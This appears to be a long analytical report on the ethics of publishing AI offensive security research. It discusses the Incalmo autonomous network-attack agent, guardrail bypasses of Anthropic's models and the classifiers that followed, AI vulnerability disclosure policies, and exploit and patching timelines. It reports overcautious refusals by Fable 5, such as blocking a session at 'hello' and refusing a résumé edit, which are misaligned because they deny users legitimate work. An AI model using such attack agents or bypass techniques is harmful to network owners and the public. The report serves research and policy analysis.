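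Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers. Only 159 papers, or 14% of the full sample, discussed balancing or reducing risks, and some of these just asserted that the benefits were larger. Fairness towards disadvantaged groups came up in 18. Security researchers were evidently used to reporting how they had handled a particular flaw, but they seldom discussed who would bear the remaining risk.

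Of 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about 21%. Papers about attacking agents usually belong to the second group, where authors were less in the habit of discussing ethics. The team relied partly on keywords to find ethical reasoning, which limits the counts, and the sample of published papers excludes projects that researchers abandoned.

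Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had been reviewers or committee members. Most described ethics as weighing consequences. One talked about balancing potential harm against potential positive impact, and another thought it could be unethical to refuse to do a little harm for a lot of good. But one interviewee ruled out some actions whatever the benefit, such as misleading people about the fact that they are taking part in a study.

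The researchers shared no standard for the weighing itself. They often relied on instinct, experience or what they had learned from a supervisor. One, who had helped introduce ethics sections to the field, recalled that the team had "just" started writing them after reading a little philosophy. Some had dropped projects because they found no acceptable way to do them. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do so on a university network.

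Some researchers could not tell whom their work might affect. One who studied networks explained that when you interfere with a network, you don't know who is using it, so you have to guess at the effects. This problem is worse for researchers who publish attack code, because they don't know who will run the code or whom those people will target.

Reviewers depend heavily on what authors choose to report. One interviewee thought reviewers can't determine whether research was done ethically, only whether the authors addressed the ethical issues in their paper. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than the average security researcher does. If even they go largely by instinct, a conference that asks authors to weigh benefits and harms in writing is asking many of them to do something they have never learned.

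### Incalmo and what it achieved

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) contains the kind of statement that the new rules call for. Five of the six authors are at Carnegie Mellon University and one is at Anthropic, a model provider. Their system, also called Incalmo, attacks a whole network. The authors present it as a way to automate red-team exercises, which need expensive experts.

Earlier systems had the model write individual commands, and the model often chose irrelevant steps or got the commands wrong. In Incalmo, the model only picks broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries them out with established tools and known exploits. Incalmo also keeps a record of the network outside the model, so the model doesn't have to find important details in pages of old output.

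The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. One imitated the network of the credit bureau Equifax. In 2017, attackers got into Equifax's network through a flaw that had been public for two months, found unencrypted passwords and took data from 48 databases. Each test network contained *critical assets*, meaning important machines or data. Incalmo had five attempts per network, each limited to 75 minutes.

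With Anthropic's model Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with three for the best earlier system using the same model. Singer and colleagues report that successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most about $15 in model fees, although one chart caption gives 14 to 70 minutes for capturing every asset.

The figure of 37 is generous, because capturing one asset in one of five attempts counted as success. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and captured every asset on nine. Nobody was watching for the attack or trying to block it, and Incalmo used only known flaws. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Incalmo could get through a well-monitored company network.

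It does show that the scaffold, which the researchers released, made the difference. In nine of ten networks, Incalmo with small models did better than the earlier system with large ones. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and left only 19 narrow ones, all ten models they tried failed in every network.

### The ethics statement, group by group

Singer and colleagues concentrate on beneficence and consider five groups.

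| Group | Benefits they name | Harms they name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model providers | Profit from tools that use their models to find security gaps | Damaged reputation if attackers use their models; lost profit if new rules restrict them |
| Companies | Finding gaps in their own security | Attacks by criminals who use the tool |
| Policymakers | Better measurements of what models can do | None |
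| Security vendors | Help in assessing networks; cheaper and faster exercises for customers | None |
| Society at large | Prevention of some attacks | Easier attacks for criminals |

They decided to go ahead because they believed that the benefits of automated red-teaming outweigh the potential harms. They cite similar systems that other researchers had released, and argue that dual-use tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. To mitigate the harms, they notified model providers, who could then add guardrails if they wished. This is more than most authors offer, as 7% of papers in Happe and Cito's audit documented both an explicit weighing and a decision.

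The entry for model providers mixes business interests with ethics. By the Menlo Report's standard, a provider's profit should count for little against a break-in at a hospital. The statement lists regulation only as a burden on providers. But a new rule that kept criminals from using a model would benefit companies and the public, and the statement doesn't connect that benefit to the burden on providers.

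Singer and colleagues name no harm to policymakers, although an official could mistake a success rate from networks without defenders for a forecast. They also name no harm to security vendors, even though some vendors sell the kind of exercise that Incalmo offers for free.

In its entries for companies and society, the statement describes the real conflict, which is that owners can use the tool to test their networks and criminals can use it to attack them. But neither entry estimates which effect is larger. They say only that publication could help or hurt, which is true of every dual-use tool.

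### What the statement leaves out

Attackers have no entry of their own. They appear as "bad actors" in the entries for other groups, but Singer and colleagues never ask what kind of attacker would gain, or how much. This gap is common, as only 31% of papers in Happe and Cito's audit counted adversaries as an affected party.

In the experiment, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the best earlier system, using the same model, succeeded in three, so someone who downloads Incalmo gets a much better attack tool. Singer and colleagues report that the earlier systems they tested mostly failed, including Caldera, a widely used tool that works without a language model. These results are hard to reconcile with their statement that Incalmo poses risks similar to those of earlier attack systems.

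A better defence of the release, which the researchers don't make, is that Incalmo is probably more useful at present to owners testing their own networks than to criminals, at least where somebody is monitoring the network. Incalmo doesn't take defenders into account, and a criminal usually has to avoid detection, whereas an owner has no need to hide. However, Singer and colleagues suggest adding features that evade detection as future work, and anyone with the code can try to add them.

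The argument is also weaker for small organisations, which the statement doesn't distinguish from large ones. A bank with a security team can run Incalmo, interpret the results and fix what it finds. A firm with no security staff and 30 machines, about the size of the test networks, is unlikely to run the tool and may not notice when someone else does. The $15 fee covers only the model, and repairs take staff time that a small firm may not have. The release therefore raises the same question of justice as the clinic example, which the statement barely addresses. The statement also has no entry for schools and public hospitals, which aren't companies.

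Software maintainers are missing too. Their absence probably matters less here, because Incalmo relies on publicly known flaws and there were no new ones to report. Still, maintainers may have to deal with worried users if attacks on old versions increase. A more serious omission is the people whose records are in a company's databases. They would be harmed by data theft, yet they appear only as part of "society at large".

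Singer and colleagues give no likelihood in any group's entry. They had no reliable way to calculate one, but they could have stated what share of organisations they assumed would run such a tool and fix the gaps it found.

They also made a single decision about "this research" as a whole, without separating the experiments from their publication. The experiments ran on emulated networks and, as far as the paper reports, harmed no outsider, so running them needs little defence. Nearly all of the danger comes from releasing the system. To justify the release, Singer and colleagues rely mainly on the overall balance of benefits, on reproducibility and on the practice of earlier authors, though USENIX would not accept earlier practice as sufficient by itself. Reproducibility is a good reason to give other researchers the code, but it doesn't by itself explain why everyone should have it.

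Singer and colleagues released the system, the test networks and the prompts to the public without restrictions, so the only safeguard against misuse is how model providers respond to the warning. That safeguard had some effect in 2025. They could not test some of OpenAI's newest models because a guardrail stopped those models from carrying out attacks, and they got meaningful results only with closed-weight models. But the code will stay public, and the safeguard will disappear once an open-weight model can run Incalmo well enough.

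## Companies that provide AI models

Singer and colleagues told model providers about Incalmo and left it to them to add guardrails. Providers learn something valuable about their own models from such a disclosure, but guardrails cost money and can also block customers who are trying to defend their systems.

### What a provider gains

A provider tests its models before release, but outsiders run them in scaffolds the provider may not have tried. A provider that had tested Sonnet 4 only with the systems that came before Incalmo would have badly underestimated the model's ability to carry out attacks. A published result can correct that mistake before criminals build something similar.

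Providers can also use the prompts and logs behind a result to see what an AI-led attack looks like from their side, and to build *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

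Independent tests can help a provider more than its own tests, because customers and governments have reason to doubt a company's praise of its product. When Anthropic made strong claims for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. Security Point Break (2026) reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises that imitate real attacks.

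AI companies can also sell their models for security work. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. According to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026), Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits, and the partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. A partner that builds its security work around the model may well pay for it once the credits run out.

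### What a provider loses

When a paper reports that a model often succeeds at hacking tasks, the result can attract criminals as well as security buyers. The provider then has more attackers to find and ban, and its reputation suffers if it misses some.

Regulation can do more harm to providers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone for almost three weeks because of US export controls, which CyberScoop linked to reports of guardrail bypasses.

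Companies need staff to respond to a result. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards. After the Amazon report, it trained the new classifier and announced a team to watch the main channels around the clock for bypass reports. The staff increase came before the report, so only the later work could have resulted from it.

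These business losses matter to the ethics of publication mainly because they give the provider a reason to act, and its customers bear part of the burden.

### Warnings that also advertise

Providers publish results on the offensive capabilities of their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier (2026) reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that only about 50 organisations got access. With such an announcement, a provider warns defenders and also shows customers that it has a very strong model. In its June launch post for Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that models of this class could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper, and advertised Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the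 world".

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the April announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He noted that OpenAI soon announced a model that it also considered too dangerous for the public. His main factual objection was that the security company Aisle had replicated Anthropic's vulnerability findings with older, cheaper, public models.

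According to Mashable, Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the announcement omitted the rate of false positives, a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review needed. Without these facts, the claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities is hard to interpret. If experts had to discard nine wrong reports for every correct one, the model would be much less useful to both attackers and defenders. When Anthropic later published a status report on Glasswing, Schneier criticised the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* for withholding details and pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

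The AI critic Gary Marcus saw the release of Fable 5 as further proof of hype, because Anthropic had added some guardrails to the supposedly dangerous model and put it on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compared this with 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous. Several people behind that decision now work at Anthropic.

Marcus's argument is weaker than the other two. Anthropic says it stated in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and the June release fits that plan. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* also considers why a company would release Fable if Mythos is so dangerous, and finds Anthropic's actions understandable.

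There is also evidence that the capabilities are real. The UK institute's tests did not rely on Anthropic's claims. Schneier himself accepts that the new models can turn flaws into working exploits without human help, which he distinguishes from finding flaws, the ability Aisle replicated. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security firm Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. His opinion carries some weight, though security firms also benefit when customers worry about attacks. Platformer's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

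A company that keeps its best model off the market gives up sales, which suggests that it takes the danger seriously. How much it gives up is uncertain, because a company short of computing capacity loses less by turning customers away. In June, Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity.

A true warning can also be good advertising, so readers don't have to settle Anthropic's motives. The evidence that these models are dangerous when skilled people use them is stronger than the evidence that only one company has them. Anthropic's emphasis changed with its situation, and each time it chose the comparison that helped it. After the US government restricted Fable 5, the company reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report. This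 does not contradict the launch post, which described Mythos 5 without its security guardrails.

### Where outsiders can report a weakness

Researchers who find a weakness in a model need a way to report it to the company. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Another 40% ran a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays for valid reports, and the rest accepted reports without promising payment.

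Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Model providers did better than makers of AI applications and tools, with about half mentioning these vulnerabilities and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common types of report.

| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
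| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Guardrail bypass, or "jailbreaking" | 3 | 8 |

Companies readily accept reports of broken security rules, such as one customer reading another's data, but they are much less willing to accept reports that someone could misuse the model while it works as designed. One reason Google's policy gives is that a bypass only "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into telling an offensive joke, but much less when the user gets help attacking a hospital, because the patients are harmed outside the session.

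Eight companies said they excluded AI reports because the reports demonstrated too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Only two said they could not patch the problem. One of the two, OpenAI, argued that model safety issues are unsuitable for bug bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. It accepted such reports through another channel, without payment. Google called abuse risks "often inherent to product features" and set up a separate programme for them. Anthropic took the view that safeguards improve with attention, and expanded its bug bounty to include them. In mid-2026 it also opened a programme for bypasses of Fable 5's security guardrails.

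Piao and colleagues could study only published policies, so they may have missed private arrangements. A company whose policy does not mention AI may still act on a report. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed AI vulnerabilities that its policy does not mention. The data also end in August 2025, and companies were changing their policies quickly.

Piao and colleagues name 17 types of report, none of which is an offensive capability result. If the team with the clinic agent needed no bypass to make it work, the team's finding would not clearly fit any of the 17. This may be one reason authors in Happe and Cito's audit so rarely reported contacting a provider.

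### Why providers cannot simply patch a guardrail

A software flaw usually comes from particular lines of code or a particular setting. The maker changes it, checks that the old exploit fails and releases the patch. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single line of code determines which requests it refuses. The provider can retrain the model or add a classifier, but both only make a harmful answer less likely, and an attacker can keep rewording the request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to bypasses, and notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

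Dual use makes the problem harder. The maker of a booking site can stop strangers from reading patient records without harming honest users. But the site's owner and a thief may use exactly the same words to ask for help finding flaws in its code. Anthropic explains in its account of Fable 5's safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A classifier often can't determine either from the conversation alone.

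A provider has to decide how suspicious a request must look before its classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A small bypass then tends to unlock only harmless work, and an attacker needs a much more effective bypass to get dangerous help.

The margin can cause many refusals of legitimate work because most requests are legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful. At one setting, the classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. At a stricter setting, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, or 1,000 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. That may be worth it if a harmful request could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

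Providers have one advantage over software makers. A new classifier on a provider's servers applies to every user at once, whereas a software patch has no effect until owners install it. Providers lose this advantage with open-weight models because they cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

Since providers can't prevent every bypass, they have to decide which ones to deal with first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A public bypass gets the maximum score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a bypass can therefore raise its severity score.

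The scale roughly measures a bypass's counterfactual effect. If a bypass gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, its initial rating is the lowest possible, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been dangerous, but it would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

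### Security work that Claude Fable 5 refused

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers pass risky security requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic admitted at launch that these safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, and told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some benign requests at first. Anthropic also said that the safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most users presumably never ask about security, so the rate for security staff was probably much higher.

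Complaints appeared within a day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that Fable rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, TechCrunch). Another press report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, described users' bug reports that Fable had refused to help edit a security architect's résumé and had blocked a session where the user had typed only "hello!".

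Fable 5 refused some security tasks by mistake and others because of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic later listed the tasks that the classifiers should block and those they should allow. They should block penetration testing, red-teaming, bug-bounty work and writing exploits, although the company recognises these as part of security professionals' daily work. It intends to block them in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. The classifiers should allow secure coding, log analysis and incident response. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes such as refusing to help an analyst with a server log, but testers need Anthropic to change its policy or accept them as vetted users of Mythos 5.

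(Anthropic did apologise that week, but for something else. As Willison (2026) noted, the apology concerned hidden limits on requests about developing AI models.)

The Amazon report made matters worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet according to its own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the report. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to this technique could use another model, and the classifier would have done little for security while causing more refusals for programmers. It did help address the government's concerns, which mattered to everyone who wanted Fable 5 back.

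Refusals can also hurt during an emergency, as Hugging Face's staff found when Opus would not help them investigate the July break-in. Switching to another model in the middle of an attack takes staff that a large company may have but a clinic with one part-time administrator probably lacks.

Customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect misuse spread over many requests. In September it introduced protections that it described as equivalent to keeping no data, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

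Anthropic has since loosened the guardrails. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 hands over security requests less often than Fable 5 did, and that Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training. A model that is less skilled at attacking has less for guardrails to block. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards over time, but it also had a commercial reason. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

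## Organisations that run or maintain software

Model providers can update a classifier for every user at once, but software owners have to install each patch themselves. When a flaw in booking software used by many clinics becomes public, each clinic has to hear about it, then get, test and install a fix. An attacker with a working exploit can target any clinic that has not yet installed the fix.

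### The race after publication

The more machines an organisation has, the more likely it is to leave at least one unpatched. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of being missed. With 30 machines, the chance that at least one is still open is about 26%. With 300, it is about 95%. Large organisations therefore need monitoring as well as patching, to catch intruders who get in through a machine that was missed.

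AI speeds up some steps of the race much more than others. The table is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

| Side | Step | What AI changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders | Learn of the weakness | Large gain: a model can search an organisation's own code before anyone else reports the flaw |
| Defenders | Obtain a fix | Some gain: a model can draft a fix, but the software's maker has to review and release it |
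| Defenders | Test the fix | Some gain: a model can write tests, but staff have to try the fix on their own systems |
| Defenders | Install the fix | Little gain: someone has to approve the downtime and reach every machine |
| Attackers | Learn of the weakness | Large gain: a vague hint may be enough |
| Attackers | Build an exploit | Large gain: a model can do much of the specialist work |
| Attackers | Find an exposed system | Little gain: ordinary scanners already do this quickly |

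Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, starting from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. This is one person's account, not an experiment, but it suggests that attackers can sometimes start work before a flaw is officially announced.

In 2025, 93% of the models that the security firm Forescout tested failed to build a working exploit. In 2026, four of eight models built one by themselves in a simple exercise, and two of those four also solved a harder one. The comparison exaggerates the progress because the 2025 test included poor models from criminal forums and the 2026 test left them out. The models also worked as agents in 2026, whereas a person had carried out their instructions in 2025.

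Defenders have good reasons to be slow to install patches. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites an older study in which more than 10% of security patches had bugs. A clinic that installs a faulty patch may lose its booking system even if nobody attacks it.

If an organisation starts installing a fix on the same day attackers start building an exploit, it is exposed for roughly the number of days it takes to install the fix minus the number attackers take to build the exploit. Suppose AI cuts the attackers' time from seven days to one. An organisation that patches in 40 days is then exposed for 39 days instead of 33. One that patches in five days used to finish before the first attack, but is now exposed for four days. Faster exploits can therefore expose organisations that used to patch in time, while slower ones were already exposed.

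### Whether disclosure makes software makers patch sooner

Publication can help defenders by putting pressure on software makers to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly makers released patches for publicly disclosed flaws and for those still private. It estimated that disclosure made an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to be patched at any given moment.

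The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and suggested that the simple comparison contradicts the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patches. The comparison and the belief could both be right if software makers hear privately about the worst flaws and fix those first. Public flaws would then appear to get patched more slowly, even if publicity speeds up each patch. A statistical model that accounts for severity can separate the two effects, but only to the extent that its severity scores are accurate.

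The data behind the estimate are also more than 20 years old. Today people who find flaws often give the software's maker a deadline, so the pressure comes from the threat of publication, which the maker can avoid by patching in time. The study supports setting a credible deadline more than publishing on the first day.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras looked at what attackers do with the information. They used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products between 2008 and 2011. They listed malicious files that exploited flaws already public by the time of the study, then searched older download records for the same files. If a file had appeared before its flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

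The study identified 18 flaws exploited in zero-day attacks, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed, and 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold.

The upper figure is well known, but part of the increase could come from a change in how attacks were counted. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files for the period before disclosure and detections by antivirus software for the period afterwards, when the software had been updated to recognise the attacks. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so the data cannot show how many attacks would have happened without disclosure.

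Even so, the change of method is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. The change in victims also matters. Before disclosure, a few attackers used most of these flaws against a small number of targets, but afterwards many attackers could use them against anyone who had not patched. Disclosure may protect a company that spies have been watching for ten months and, in the same week, put thousands of small offices at risk.

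Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone about the flaw at once. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to study when attacks on each flaw began, how far they spread and when they stopped.

Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms. But attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers infer that defenders put countermeasures in place sooner, so attackers moved on to other flaws. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found a slight fall in total attacks.

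The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage. Alerts count attempts, and an attempt in the first week is more likely to succeed than one made after most firms have installed the patch. The firms also paid a company to watch their networks, so they probably reacted faster than the average clinic would. For organisations without such help, full disclosure could make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier.

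The 2015 paper also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. The researchers suggest that attackers may choose these busy periods on purpose, because defenders are overstretched. This result has become more important with AI, because defenders would be overstretched all the time if AI constantly produced many reports of new flaws.

### How fast attackers move now

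Many of the alarming recent figures on the time from disclosure to exploitation actually measure something else. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports the best-known series, from a website called the Zero Day Clock. Its average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026.

The average covers only the small minority of flaws with a known exploit, and it is biased towards short times for recent years. A flaw from 2021 has had five years to be exploited, but one from early 2026 is in the data only if somebody exploited it within months. The average would therefore fall even if attackers had not become any faster.

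Catalogues of exploited flaws also distort the data for older years. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which analysed 1,632 records from the EU's vulnerability database, notes that the US catalogue began in 2021 and the European one in 2024. Older flaws could only be added late, which makes past attackers look slower than they were. *Certifying Ghosts* removes the affected years, which corrects this distortion but not the one in recent years, and still concludes that the window for exploited flaws has shrunk to days.

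Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, made the most careful check in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. They examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and traced every date to the record behind it. For about two thirds of the flaws, the "exploitation date" was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. For 1,041 of these, it was a day when somebody added a whole batch. Only 15.7% of the 3,758 flaws had any dated evidence of a patch. In a first version of the measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates turned out to be the dates when somebody published exploit code.

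Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 366 flaws left after excluding the batches and the cases where they could not tell which date came first. For 307 of these, the evidence of a patch came before the evidence of exploitation. For the other 59, it came afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days. They warn that the order of the evidence does not prove which event happened first, since both kinds of evidence can lag behind the events. Such records are far too imprecise to support an average time to exploitation quoted to the hour.

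Commercial data are mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 23.4% of newly listed exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 28.9% in 2025. But the company also says that flaws now reach its list much faster overall, at a median of 80 days after publication. About 30% of the 495 flaws in its half-year data were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation first appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded from its own statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

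Estimates of how long organisations take to patch disagree too:

- A report by the ratings company Moody's gives a median of 87 days for flaws with known attacks, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.
- Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives a median of 43 days, up from 32, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*.
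- The testing company Synack reports that its customers' average fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026).

These figures come from different groups of organisations. Synack's customers pay for continuous testing and presumably care more about patching than most. Well-equipped organisations may well be getting faster while the rest get slower, but these three figures can't establish it.

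Attackers seem to exploit many of the most important flaws before organisations fix them. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent exploited flaws across 10,000 organisations and found that owners fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and chose prominent flaws, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

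*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US firms that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, mainly with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 1.4%. The share can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before, because it halves when firms disclose twice as many. The number of exploited flaws is a more useful measure, and it did not rise, so the thousands of extra disclosures apparently gave attackers little they could use. But Mosk could observe only when makers released fixes, not when users installed them, and the data cover just a few months.

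### From single flaws to attack agents

These studies are about single flaws, so their results apply only partly to a published attack agent. A single flaw is in one maker's software, and that maker can respond to pressure by writing a patch. But if an agent breaks into networks through old flaws and weak passwords, most of the patches already exist, and the pressure that Arora and colleagues measured would affect nobody, except perhaps the model provider.

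The timing of attacks probably differs too. In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, attacks on a flaw died out once enough firms had countermeasures. An attacker with an agent can point it at the next flaw, so there is no reason to expect fewer later attacks to offset the early ones.

The jump in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found is a poor guide for a different reason. In that study, attackers learned of a new flaw through its disclosure. An agent that uses only known flaws reveals no new ones, but it reduces the work each attack takes. Any extra attacks would probably be spread across many old flaws, so there might be no visible jump for any one of them. VulnCheck's data on flaws more than a year old suggest that attackers still have plenty to choose from.

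The finding about busy periods applies best to AI agents, because it depends on how much work defenders have, whatever the cause. An agent that lets attackers try 20 old flaws in an afternoon creates the same problem as 20 new announcements, at least for an organisation with one administrator.

Network owners can also learn more from an agent than from a report of a flaw. If they run it on their own systems, it may reveal a forgotten server or a reused password that no software maker could have warned them about.

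### Unequal capacity to respond

When a team publishes an AI hacking agent with its code, a large firm's security staff can read the paper, run the agent on a copy of their network and rank the flaws it finds. The firm has spare servers for testing patches and can pay for a night of downtime. Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute told a London conference that companies could use models like Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own systems quickly (Computer Weekly, *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*), which is realistic for firms with the staff to do it.

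A small firm is unlikely to hear of the paper. It may still be safe if its software updates itself or runs on a supplier's servers, and a bakery with a hosted till system might get a patch before a bank does. The danger is in equipment that nobody maintains. Forescout found new flaws in OpenNDS, open-source software that many routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show visitors a login page. A café owner with such a router probably doesn't know it contains OpenNDS, and can't install a fix until the router's manufacturer provides one.

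Hospitals often can't quickly fix a vulnerability they know about. Staff can't restart a machine that is keeping a patient alive, and they may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve a change to its software. Forescout lists medical devices among the equipment that owners often leave unmanaged and unpatched. A hospital can limit the danger without a patch by putting such devices on a separate network, but this takes planning and specialists.

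Local governments run many unrelated services, from school records to water bills, often on old software and with a yearly budget. If the council has already spent this year's money, a fix that requires a new server may have to wait. VulnCheck describes a 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recommends patching the most dangerous exploited flaws within three days. CISA's directives bind federal agencies, not town councils, and a town with only one technician would struggle to meet a three-day deadline while that person is on holiday.

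The same paper can thus lower the large firm's risk and raise everyone else's. Even if the agent's release prevents more break-ins than it causes, as in the break-even example, the large firm may get most of the benefit while the hospital and the town suffer most of the harm. Attackers who find large firms harder to enter may also turn to easier targets. Half of organisations take longer than the median of 43 days to install a patch, and the agent is most dangerous to them.

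In their summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warn that disclosure may do more harm to weaker, poorer or less sophisticated parts of society, and may do less good when the people who have to respond are already overburdened. An author can't increase a town's budget, but can tell suppliers who look after many small customers before releasing the code, because one company that updates 500 clinics is easier to reach than all 500 clinics.

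### Volunteer maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source code whose maintainers work in their spare time. Unlike a clinic that only runs the software, maintainers have to write the fixes. AI lets almost anyone search their code for flaws and send them the results, and they have to check every report.

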